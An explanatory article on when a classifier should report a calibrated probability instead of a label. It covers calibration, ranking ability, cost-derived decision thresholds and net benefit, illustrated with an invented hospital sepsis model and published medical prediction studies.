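# When a model should report a probability rather than a decision

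## Labels, scores and probabilities

In machine learning, a classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into "spam" and "not spam" or scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". It can report a label, which names the class without indicating how likely it is to be correct, or a probability estimate, which is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the chance that the outcome is true for cases like the one at hand. Most classifiers compute a number first and derive the label from it, so the designer chooses whether to pass that number on to whoever acts on the result. This choice matters most when a person makes the final decision, when the system can refer hard cases to someone else, or when the consequences of a mistake vary between settings.

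The running example here comes from medicine, as does much of the literature, but its numbers are invented. A hospital runs a model on every newly admitted patient to find those who will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, during their stay. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 develop it, so the base rate, the share of patients who develop sepsis, is 10%.

### From score to label

Suppose the model is a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. It starts from a constant, here −4.4, and adds 1.0 for a fast pulse, 1.2 for rapid breathing, and 0.6 for each unit of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissue is short of oxygen. A patient with a fast pulse, rapid breathing and a lactate level of 3.0 scores −4.4 + 1.0 + 1.2 + 1.8 = −0.4. The model then converts this score *z* to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z), which gives 0.40.

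A score is any number that a model attaches to a case, so −0.4 and 0.40 are both scores. The second could be a probability because it lies between 0 and 1, but whether to read it as one depends on how often the patients who receive it have the predicted outcome.

The software produces a label by comparing the score with a threshold, the value at or above which the hospital acts. Here the threshold is 15%, which would normally reflect how much worse a miss (no action for a patient who develops sepsis) is than a false alarm (action for one who does not). The patient at 40% gets a flag, as does a patient at 16%, but one at 14% does not. In *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) object that classification treats everyone in a class as though they had the same risk, and separates people on either side of the threshold whose risks are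 nearly equal. Nobody can recover the score from the flag afterwards, so a short-staffed night shift that wants to see only patients above 30% needs the stored scores.

The error rates that people tend to quote as properties of the model also depend on the threshold. Wynants and colleagues give figures for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In the same patients, ADNEX caught 97% of the cancers and correctly cleared 70% of the benign tumours at a threshold of 10%, but caught 76% and cleared 90% at a threshold of 50%.

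A label can hide a large chance of the opposite outcome. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of hospital deaths among neurocritical care patients, found that nearly 70% of the patients its model classified as high risk survived to discharge. A family told only "high risk of death" would probably assume that most such patients die. The study warns of premature pessimism and advises against using its threshold to limit treatment.

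*Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), an essay by a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, calls classification a premature decision in many settings, because whoever sets the rule also decides how much each kind of error matters, in place of the person who should make that judgment. This goes too far for some hospital wards. As Wynants and colleagues concede, emergency medicine leaves little room for deliberation, so a risk group tied to a recommended action helps there.

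### Calibration

Estimates are calibrated when they match frequencies. Write *Y* = 1 if the patient develops sepsis and *Y* = 0 if not, and let p̂ be the model's estimate. The condition, which Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, states for any yes-or-no outcome, is

P(*Y* = 1 | p̂ = *p*) = *p*

for every value *p* that the model actually produces. In words: of the patients given 40%, 40% develop sepsis; of those given 5%, 5% do. The table shows how this might look for the hospital's 1,000 patients, with each estimate rounded to the nearest of five values.

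| Estimate | Patients | Sepsis cases predicted | Sepsis cases observed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 400 | 8 | 7 | 1.8% |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 11 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 180 | 18 | 18 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 120 | 24 | 25 | 20.8% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 39 | 39.0% |

In the second-to-last row, the estimates predicted 24 cases and there were 25. Chance produces gaps of that size in groups this small, so they are not a reason to call the model miscalibrated.

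Calibration makes it possible to plan. The bottom two rows hold the 220 patients above the 15% threshold, and their estimates add up to 64 cases, which is also the number observed. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) takes the basic meaning of calibration to be that the estimates for a given set of cases should add up to the number of events. Matching frequencies at each value of the estimate is a special case. On this account, the purpose of probabilities is to predict such totals. A ward manager who knows that 64 of the flagged patients will need intensive treatment can arrange beds and staff for 64 without knowing which patients will need them.

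A doctor could have made a cruder version of the same forecast from the flag alone. A hospital that kept records could learn that about 29% of flagged patients develop sepsis. But that figure combines a group at about 20% risk with a group at about 40%, and a doctor who sees only the flag cannot tell which group a patient belongs to.

### Ranking ability

A model can satisfy the calibration condition and still be no help to clinicians. A second model could give every patient the base rate, 10%, regardless of pulse, breathing and lactate. Of the 1,000 patients given 10%, 100 develop sepsis, so the condition holds exactly. Simeone uses the same construction to separate calibration from informativeness. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, gives a similar example in which it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who always announces 50% is calibrated, and so is one who announces only 0%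 or 100% and is always right.

The base-rate model lacks ranking ability, which is how well scores place positive cases above negative ones, regardless of the scores' actual values. Ranking ability is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a value of 1 means that every patient with the outcome scores higher than every patient without it.

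A third model ranks the patients perfectly by risk but reports probabilities twice as high as the true frequencies, from 4% where the true frequency is 2% up to 80% where it is 40%. Doubling every probability doesn't change the order of the patients, so it doesn't change the AUROC. Even with a perfect ranking by risk, the AUROC is below 1 because a few low-risk patients fall ill and most high-risk patients do not.

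| Model | Estimates | Cases predicted | Cases observed | AUROC | Flags at a 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% to 40% | 100 | 100 | 0.80 | 220 |
| Base rate for everyone | 10% | 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Doubled | 4% to 80% | 200 | 100 | 0.80 | 400 |

If the hospital has one specialist nurse who can visit the 100 patients most at risk, the doubled model picks the same 100 as the original. If staff act on everyone above 15%, the doubled model flags 180 more patients, only 18 of whom develop sepsis. If staff tell a family the model's figure of 80%, the family is misinformed about the risk.

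In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) consider what would happen if all of the ADNEX model's probabilities were divided by 100. The AUROC would not change, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

Real models can also rank patients well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUROC of 0.771 and good calibration. NICE Framingham ranked patients slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while NICE Framingham would select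 206. ADNEX underestimated risk when researchers tested it on 894 women from a later period. Its AUROC was an excellent 0.91, but 23% more tumours were malignant than it had predicted.

A hospital with records of past outcomes can recalibrate the doubled model, in this case by halving every number. Recalibration can't fix the base-rate model, because its output doesn't distinguish one patient from another. If a model already ranks patients well, poor calibration is therefore usually easier to fix than poor ranking would be, provided somebody checks for it. Researchers often don't check. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that studies of machine-learning models in medicine leave out calibration more often than any other performance measure. A reader who has only the AUROC cannot tell the original model from the doubled one.

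The same split appears outside medicine. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models as agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, and asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. They were also generally better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and file handling, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Like the base-rate model, an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is right on average, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which answers to check.

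### A confusion over "discriminative"

Medical statisticians call ranking ability "discrimination", but in machine learning "discriminative" refers to a family of models. A discriminative model learns directly how the outcome depends on the inputs. A generative model learns what the inputs look like within each class, along with the base rate, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Discriminative models can output more than labels. Logistic regression outputs a probability estimate, while a support vector machine outputs only a distance from a dividing boundary, which a further fitting step can convert into an estimate. Naive Bayes, a common generative model, also outputs probabilities, but they are often badly distorted.

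Knowing the model family is therefore not enough to tell whether the numbers are reliable, or whether the user gets a probability or a decision. The hospital's logistic regression can supply either a probability or a decision.

### What a probability means for one patient

The patient with the 40% estimate will either develop sepsis or not, and her case can't be repeated to measure a frequency. The hospital can, however, count the outcomes of patients who received the same estimate. The 40% is a frequency among the cases that the model treats alike. Dawid uses the term "individualized risk" for a group frequency applied to one member of the group, to distinguish it from the "individual risk" that a person may imagine is intrinsic to her.

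Such a frequency depends on the information the model uses. Suppose the hospital adds a test of kidney function, which splits the 100 patients at 40% into 50 for whom the frequency is 20% and 50 for whom it is 60%. Both the old model and the new one are calibrated. Our patient is in the second group, so her estimate rises from 40% to 60%, although nothing about her has changed. Dawid shows that, in general, valid estimates made with more information vary around those made with less and average out to them.

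Adding more information about a person does not eventually produce a single final probability. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, give the example of Alice, whose insurer wants to know her chance of dying within a year. The insurer could use the death rate among women of her age with her blood pressure, or it could also match her weight, job and vaccination history. Each choice puts her in a different group with a different death rate, and matching on everything leaves a group too small to estimate a rate from. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It has practical effects in clinics. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) points out that valid methods can assign the same patient very different risks.

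Stern takes the discordance as grounds for doubting that a patient has a single true risk. Höltgen agrees that there is no true value to discover but does not see this as a problem, because one can choose the method that promises calibration on the cases one cares about. Höltgen and Dawid both use the actress Angelina Jolie as a test case. She wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87% because of a faulty gene. Höltgen holds that she could rightly call this her own risk, so long as she understood that it came from a particular way of grouping women and that another grouping would give a different figure.

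Roth and colleagues add that a hospital can use disagreement between two models to improve them. If the models differ substantially for many patients, the hospital can find a large group for which their average predictions also differ, and count the outcomes in that group. At least one model must be wrong about the group. Correcting that model lowers its error, and after a limited number of rounds the two models agree about almost everyone. The procedure guarantees agreement, but the predictions they agree on may still be wrong. For example, no one can tell from rainfall records whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or a random half of the days were certain to be wet from the start.

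Höltgen's position seems good enough for running a ward, because the hospital mostly needs accurate totals for the groups it treats. It also makes clear when a doctor should depart from the model's number. If the doctor knows that the patient has lost her spleen, which raises the danger from infection, and the model has no input for that, then the 40% describes a wider group than patients like her.

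## Setting the point at which to act

Whether a doctor should start treating a patient who has an estimated 40% chance of sepsis depends on how much harm a needless treatment does compared with a missed case. Once somebody has put a figure on that comparison, the threshold for treatment follows by arithmetic.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose that a miss costs C_miss, a false alarm costs C_false alarm, and correct decisions cost nothing. The unit can be money, days of illness or anything else that suits the problem. If the patient's chance of sepsis is *p*, leaving her untreated has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, because it is a mistake only if she has sepsis. Treating her has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false alarm. Treatment is the cheaper choice when

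(1 − *p*) × C_false alarm < *p* × C_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

The right-hand side is the threshold, *t*. If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, *t* is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. At that probability, the expected harm is 0.9 with treatment (0.9 × 1) or without it (0.1 × 9). If the two mistakes are equally bad, *t* is 50%. The hospital's threshold of 15% implies that a miss is 85/15, or about 5.7, times as bad as a false alarm.

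The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Correct decisions often have costs too, since treated patients can still do badly. The general formula in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) subtracts the cost of correctly leaving a patient untreated from the cost of a false alarm, and the cost of correctly treating a patient from the cost of a miss.

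The threshold can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank must approve or refuse credit card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, while refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment when it is above about 4%. If each payment has a 5% chance of being fraudulent, the bank should approve the smaller one and refuse the larger one. If the model only labelled both payments "legitimate", the bank could not tell that it should refuse the larger one.

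### More than two actions

With several possible actions, the rule is to work out the expected cost of each and take the lowest. For an action *a* and possible outcomes *y*, the expected cost is

Σ P(*y*) × C(*a*, *y*),

where the sum runs over all outcomes and C(*a*, *y*) is the cost of taking action *a* when the outcome is *y*. Suppose the hospital can also repeat the blood test in two hours, which delays treatment for those who need it but spares most of the others. The costs here are again invented.

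| Action | Cost if sepsis | Cost if no sepsis | Expected cost at 2% | Expected cost at 10% | Expected cost at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 3.60 |
| Repeat the test | 3 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
| Treat now | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Routine care has the lowest expected loss when the probability is below about 3%, repeating the test does between 3% and 21%, and immediate treatment does above 21%. These two thresholds replace the old one of 10%, and a flag set at 10% would not help to find them. Of the hospital's 1,000 patients, 400 would get routine care, 500 a second test and 100 immediate treatment. Referral to a senior doctor can be added to the same table as another row with its own losses.

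The calculation works for any number of outcomes, and the best action isn't always the one that suits the most likely outcome. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, estimates the chance of a benign tumour and of four classes of malignant tumour. A woman could have a 60% chance of a benign tumour and a 10% chance of each malignant class. "Benign" is by far the most likely class, but a surgeon would plan for the 40% chance of cancer.

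### Where the costs come from

Few hospitals have a table rating the harm of each kind of error. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) suggests asking doctors about risks instead. Nearly every doctor would skip a biopsy for prostate cancer at a 1% risk and recommend one at 99%. The questioner can then move these two figures closer together until the doctor is unsure, and that risk is the threshold. Doctors can also say how many biopsies they would do, at most, to find one dangerous cancer. A doctor who answers ten has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

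The risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The threshold is a 10% risk of heart attack, where the drug lowers the risk by 1 percentage point and so its benefit equals its harm. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would fall to 5% with no change to the model or the patient.

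Doctors also disagree about where to set the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for advanced surgery on an ovarian tumour. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated, while one who uses 40% accepts up to three for every two cancers. Official thresholds change too. Wynants and colleagues recount that American heart associations lowered the accepted threshold for preventive treatment of cardiovascular disease in 2013, and that a later guideline from another national body raised it.

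It is easy to make bookkeeping errors in a cost table. Elkan criticises the table that came with a widely used German dataset on bank loans, which puts the cost of lending to a customer who defaults at 5, of refusing a good customer at 1, and of either correct decision at 0. Refusing a loan leaves the bank's cash unchanged whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same entry. The table counts the profit of 1 from a good customer as a cost when the bank refuses him but not as a gain when it lends to him, so its totals are wrong. The error does not change the threshold in this case, because under either way of counting the bank should refuse a loan when the chance of default is above one in six.

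### Why outcome data alone cannot supply the threshold

A statistician can't find the best threshold from past estimates and outcomes alone, because it also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Wynants and colleagues use ADNEX to illustrate this. They measure harm as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill, and put it at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors catch, 5 for needless surgery on a benign tumour, and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. Catching a cancer therefore reduces harm by 95 − 15 = 80, while needless surgery adds 5, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or 6%.

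A threshold of 31% results in the fewest errors in their data. The table below applies their published error rates to 1,000 women, 410 of whom have cancer. Its last column shows how many more women would come to severe harm than with perfect classification, based on the harm they assign to each outcome.

| Threshold | Reason for choosing it | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total errors | Extra women harmed |
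|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Costs above | 8 | 230 | 238 | 18 |
| 10% | Common recommendation | 12 | 177 | 189 | 19 |
| 31% | Fewest errors | 49 | 89 | 138 | 44 |
| 41% | Share of women with cancer | 70 | 71 | 141 | 59 |
| 50% | Usual software default | 98 | 59 | 157 | 82 |

Minimising the number of errors more than doubles the harm, because it treats a missed cancer and an unneeded operation as equally bad. Nobody could learn from a file of estimates and diagnoses that a missed cancer is 16 times worse. The ratio would be different in a country with long waiting lists, where every false alarm delays treatment for somebody who needs it.

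The harms assigned to each kind of error are rough guesses, but the table suggests that a rough ratio between them is enough to avoid the worst thresholds. Moving the threshold from 6% to 10% changes the total harm by about one woman in 1,000, while ignoring the ratio changes it by dozens.

Outcome data can help set the threshold once the relative harms of a miss and a false alarm are known. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for a calibrated model is 10%. When Van Calster and colleagues looked for the threshold that minimized total harm at that ratio among 894 women, they found 6%, probably because ADNEX underestimated the risk in this group. A hospital could compensate by lowering the threshold or recalibrating the model. But a threshold fitted this way is likely to change with the next sample, especially if that sample is small.

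### Thresholds that hide a choice of costs

Many projects never discuss costs, but every threshold implies a ratio between the cost of a false alarm and the cost of a missed case. The most common unexamined choice is 0.5. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in the documentation of the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, says that the library's classifiers use this threshold by default and that it is "most likely not optimal". In the sepsis example no estimate is above 40%, so at 0.5 the model flags nobody. Its accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, is 90%, but it misses all 100 cases of sepsis. If a false alarm costs 1 and a missed case costs 9, the total cost is 900. At a threshold of 10%, the model misses 18 cases and raises 318 false alarms, which reduces the total cost to 480 even though accuracy falls to 66%.

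Medical researchers often choose the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is the share of positive cases caught (sensitivity) plus the share of negative cases correctly cleared (specificity), minus 1. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this method ties the relative costs of the two errors to the base rate. If 25% of the population has the disease, the index treats one missed patient as being as bad as three false alarms. If 75% has it, one false alarm is as bad as three missed patients. Lung cancer is more common in men, so the index gives a missed case less weight in a man than in a woman, and Smits points out that an oncologist would hardly do the same. Smits objects to using the index as a default, but accepts that it can suit mass screening for a rare disease, where a positive result leads only to a doctor's appointment.

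A target such as "catch at least 90% of cancers" has a similar problem. For ADNEX, it would put the threshold somewhere between 20% and 31%, well above what the harms of each kind of error justify. In another population, the same target could require quite a different threshold.

Accuracy statistics can even get worse when a model improves. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX and kept the threshold at 10%, most summary measures of classification got markedly worse, although the probabilities were closer to the true frequencies. Recalibration raised the estimates and put more women above 10%, which caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms. A team that chose between the two versions by accuracy would have kept the miscalibrated one. The published version of this guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), states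 that, in general, no classification measure reliably gives the best score to the correct probabilities at a clinically relevant threshold, unless that threshold is 0.5 or the base rate.

Some developers leave the threshold at 0.5 and change the training data instead. Elkan proves that, in principle, a 0.5 rule can be made to behave like a 10% rule by giving each negative case one ninth of its former weight. But the estimates then no longer match frequencies in the real population, and Elkan finds that rebalancing has little effect on some standard learning methods. He recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities.

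A model for Kawasaki disease, a childhood inflammation of the blood vessels, predicted about 18 times as many coronary aneurysms as occurred, after its developers had duplicated or otherwise multiplied the rare aneurysm cases in the training data. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports that recalibration raised the ratio of observed to predicted aneurysms from 0.054 to 1.00, with a wide margin of error (0.50 to 2.00).

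### What miscalibration costs

The threshold formula gives the right decision only if *p* is right. Suppose a model gives 5% to each of 1,000 patients whose true risk is 15%. A false alarm costs 1 and a missed case costs 9, so the threshold is 10% and the hospital treats nobody. 150 patients fall ill, at a cost of 150 × 9 = 1,350. Treating everyone would have produced 850 false alarms, at a cost of 850. A manager relying on the model would have expected 50 cases, and so a cost of 450 without treatment and 950 with it. Withholding treatment therefore raised the cost by 500, when the manager would have expected it to save 500.

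The estimate does damage because it is on the wrong side of the threshold. If the model had given 2% to patients whose true risk was 8%, every decision would still have been right, because both figures are on the same side of the threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* (Mishra, McClelland and colleagues, 2021) proves that, among all rescalings of a score that keep patients in the same order, one gives the best decisions at a threshold if and only if it is calibrated at that threshold. The paper therefore proposes recalibration methods that prioritize cases near the threshold. This makes sense for a hospital with one fixed action, but a hospital that expects its costs to change, or that tells patients their risk, also needs accurate estimates away from the threshold.

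### Net benefit

Net benefit is a single number for how good a model's decisions are at a given threshold. For *n* patients it is

TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where TP is the number of true positives (flagged patients who have the condition) and FP is the number of false positives, or false alarms. The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, which is 1/9 at a threshold of 10%. Net benefit is therefore the cost that the model saves compared with treating nobody, counted in cases caught. Vickers and colleagues compare it to the profit of a wine importer who earns dollars and spends euros: the threshold sets the exchange rate between cases caught and false alarms.

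The table gives the sepsis models' figures at the hospital's threshold of 15%. At that threshold, a false alarm counts for 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, of a caught case.

| Strategy | Patients treated | True positives | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 220 | 64 | 156 | 36 |
| Model with doubled estimates | 400 | 82 | 318 | 26 |
| Treat everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | −59 |
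| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the original model is worth as much as finding 36 patients with sepsis and raising no false alarms. With this weighting, the doubled model's extra false alarms outweigh the extra cases it catches.

A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds and plots the results for the model, for treating everyone and for treating nobody. Analysts must choose the range first. Vickers and colleagues describe using the curve to choose the best threshold as a common misunderstanding, because the threshold reflects what doctors and patients value and the curve only shows whether the model helps people with those values.

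ADNEX had a higher net benefit than either default across the clinicians' whole range of thresholds, from 5% to 40%. At 10%, it flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without, for a net benefit of 0.44. Advanced surgery for every woman would give 0.43. The gap is small because nearly half of these women had cancer, so operating on everyone already has a high net benefit at a 10% threshold. The difference is equivalent to about 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, with no additional cancers missed. The size of this gain cannot be calculated from the AUROC of 0.91.

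*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) reduces the comparison with the defaults to two checks. A model beats treating nobody only if the share of flagged patients who have the outcome is above *t*, and it beats treating everyone only if the share among unflagged patients is below *t*. The original sepsis model passes both checks at a threshold of 15%, since 29% of flagged patients and just under 5% of the rest have the outcome.

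Systematic error can break either condition. When a model overestimates risk, it flags low-risk patients, which can lower the flagged group's event rate below *t* and make treating nobody the better choice. This is most likely at thresholds above the base rate. When a model underestimates risk, it fails to flag patients who need treatment, which can raise the unflagged group's event rate above *t* and make treating everyone the better choice. The 1,000 patients with a true risk of 15% are an extreme case, because the model flagged none of them at a threshold of 10%. Hoessly notes that a calibrated model does at least as well as both defaults on average, though it can still do worse within a subgroup.

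Real models have failed in this way. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk and had a lower net benefit than biopsying every man at elevated risk. Mishra and colleagues cite the American calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk as an example of overestimation. Guidelines recommended statins above 7.5%, which implies that the benefit of treating a person who would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke is about 12 times the harm of treating a person who would not. Evidence suggests that the calculator substantially overestimates risk, so doctors who follow it give statins to many people whose true risk is below the intended threshold.

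Recalibration can recover much of the loss. *Explainable, modality-adaptive radiomics for MGMT methylation prediction in high-grade glioma* reports on a model that predicts a chemical feature of brain tumours from scans. At a threshold of 57.5%, recalibration raised the model's net benefit from 0.143 to 0.264. That threshold implies that a false alarm is somewhat worse than a miss, so the figures are relevant only to clinicians who share that view.

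### A flag without an action

The neurocritical care model mentioned earlier uses a threshold that its developers set on their training data as a balanced point for describing performance, not for any particular decision. They then applied it unchanged to 5,236 patients from other American hospitals, 13.1% of whom died. Of the flagged patients, 30.3% died, compared with 5.3% of the unflagged.

Hoessly's two conditions also work for a fixed flag. Here they show that acting on the flag beats both defaults for any action whose threshold lies between about 5% and 30%. Closer observation could well be such an action, because an extra day of monitoring does little harm to a patient who would have survived anyway. Withdrawing life support would need a threshold close to 100%, if any number could justify it at all, because a false alarm can kill a patient who would have lived.

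*Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reaches a similar conclusion. It warns against using the flag to limit treatment, and restricts the model to prompting a structured reassessment and identifying patients who may need closer observation. The decision curve was favourable at thresholds between 11% and 51%, but the researchers call it exploratory because nobody has yet tested what happens when doctors act on the predictions. They want prospective studies that define an action first.

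Passing on the probability instead of the flag would help, but not enough to support a decision to withdraw treatment. The model slightly overestimated risk in the tenth of patients with the highest estimates, the group for whom doctors would be considering withdrawal. The hospital records also did not reliably distinguish patients who died despite full treatment from those who died after doctors withdrew it. If doctors in the past withdrew treatment early from patients with certain signs, the model will have learned to predict a high risk of death for patients with those signs, and the recorded deaths will appear to confirm those predictions.

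## Choosing between a label, a ranking and a probability

A label is enough for a spam filter that moves messages to a folder automatically. A nurse who can visit 100 patients a day needs only a ranking to choose which 100 to visit. Other users need the probability itself. Answering the questions below is usually enough to choose among the three.

| Question | A simpler output is enough if | Supply a probability if |
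|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Software acts on its own, or staff follow a fixed protocol | A person weighs up each case |
| Are the costs fixed and known? | Every user has the same threshold, and the developer knows it | Users have different thresholds, or the costs may change |
| Do the costs differ from case to case? | A mistake costs the same in every case | Some mistakes cost more, as with large card payments |
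| Will anyone combine the output with other evidence? | The output is the last piece of evidence | A doctor will add a later test or an examination |
| Is capacity fixed? | Staff always treat the same number of cases, so a ranking will do | Staff can choose how many cases to treat |

### What a label leaves out

A developer can turn probabilities into labels by applying a threshold, or into a ranking by sorting them, but can't recover the probabilities from either. A label doesn't show how far a patient's probability is from the threshold, and a ranking shows which of two patients is at higher risk but not whether either is likely to fall ill.

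Suppose that one doctor in the sepsis hospital sees the model's probabilities and another sees only the flag. The second doctor knows from past records that 29% of flagged patients and just under 5% of the others develop sepsis. Both treat whenever the risk they can see is above their threshold. The table compares their results for the hospital's 1,000 patients. Net benefit is the number of cases caught minus the weighted false alarms.

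| Threshold | Treated, using the flag | Treated, using probabilities | Net benefit, flag | Net benefit, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,000 | 600 | 72 | 77 |
| 7% | 220 | 400 | 52 | 58 |
| 15% | 220 | 220 | 36 | 36 |
| 25% | 220 | 100 | 12 | 19 |
| 35% | 0 | 100 | 0 | 6 |

The doctors do equally well at 15%, the threshold built into the flag. At the other four thresholds, the doctor with probabilities does better. She can't do worse on average if she uses the probabilities well, because she can work out the flag from them and copy her colleague.

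*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) describes the Blackwell order, which ranks one calibrated predictor above another if the first is at least as useful for every decision. A calibrated probability ranks at least as high as any label computed from it. Many pairs of predictors can't be ranked this way, because each is better for some decisions.

If a model reports only a label, clinics that share it can't apply their own risk thresholds for treatment. Suppose one clinic uses a cheap, mild drug and considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, so its threshold is 10%. Another has only a drug with serious side effects and considers the two errors equally bad, so its threshold is 50%. A patient with a 30% risk should get treatment at the first clinic but not at the second.

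With 100 such patients at each clinic, 30 of them ill, and a false alarm costing 1, the costs are as follows.

| Label for patients at 30% | Cost at the first clinic | Cost at the second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| "Treat" | 70 | 70 |
| "Do not treat" | 270 | 30 |

Whichever label the model gives, one clinic makes the wrong choice for all 100 patients. A compromise threshold of 25% doesn't help, because it still gives these patients a single label. The developer could supply a separate label for each clinic, but would have to know every clinic's threshold in advance and update the labels whenever one changed. With enough labels, the clinics would in effect receive a rounded probability.

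A probability is also easier to combine with later evidence. Suppose a new blood test is three times as likely to be positive in a patient with sepsis as in one without. By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies the odds of sepsis by three. A patient at 20% has odds of 1 to 4, which become 3 to 4, or 43%. A patient at 40% has odds of 2 to 3, which become 2 to 1, or 67%. A doctor who sees only the flag would start both patients at 29% and move both to 55%. If the next treatment has a threshold of 50%, she would treat both, although only the second patient should get it. The calculation assumes that the test adds the same amount of information at every level of risk. It would overstate the risk if the test mostly repeated something the model already uses, such as lactate.

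### Why calibrated probabilities are safe to act on

These arguments assume that a doctor can put the model's number straight into the threshold formula. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, present a theorem that says when this is safe. They define a decision task as a set of actions and a payoff *u*(*a*, *y*) for taking action *a* when the outcome is *y*, which is 1 or 0. Let *p*(*x*) be the model's estimate for case *x*, and let σ(*v*) be the action with the highest expected payoff if the chance of the outcome really is *v*. If the model is perfectly calibrated, then in every decision task

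E[*u*(σ(*p*(*x*)), *y*)] = max E[*u*(*s*(*p*(*x*)), *y*)],

where the maximum is over every rule *s* that chooses an action from the estimate alone. In words, no other way of using the number does better on average than taking it at face value.

The proof groups patients by their estimated chance of sepsis. Any rule that uses only the estimate must treat all the patients at 40% alike. If the model is calibrated, 40% of them have sepsis, so the best action for the group is the best action at a 40% chance. The same reasoning applies to every other group, so no rule that uses only the estimate can do better across all the patients than choosing the best action for each estimate.

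Gopalan and Hu use rain forecasts to show how one probability can serve different decisions. Someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught without one should carry it when the forecast is 10% or higher. People deciding whether to hold a party outdoors or turn off the sprinklers can use the same forecast with different thresholds. If the forecast is calibrated, each of them can apply their own threshold without asking how the forecaster produced it.

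Conversely, if taking the estimates at face value is the best policy in every decision task, the model must be perfectly calibrated. Gopalan and Hu prove this with a task in which someone announces a number *a* between 0 and 1, for a payoff of 1 − (*a* − *y*)². Someone who trusts the model announces its estimate. Compared with announcing the true frequency for each group, this lowers the average payoff by exactly the average squared gap between the estimates and the frequencies. Trusting a miscalibrated model therefore always lowers the average payoff in this task, though it may be harmless in others.

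Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so it matters how quickly the guarantee weakens. Gopalan and Hu bound the loss from trusting a model in tasks with payoffs between 0 and 1. If the average gap between estimate and frequency is *g*, the loss in the worst such task is at least *g*² and at most 2*g*. For an average gap of 5 percentage points, this worst-case loss is between 0.0025 and 0.10.

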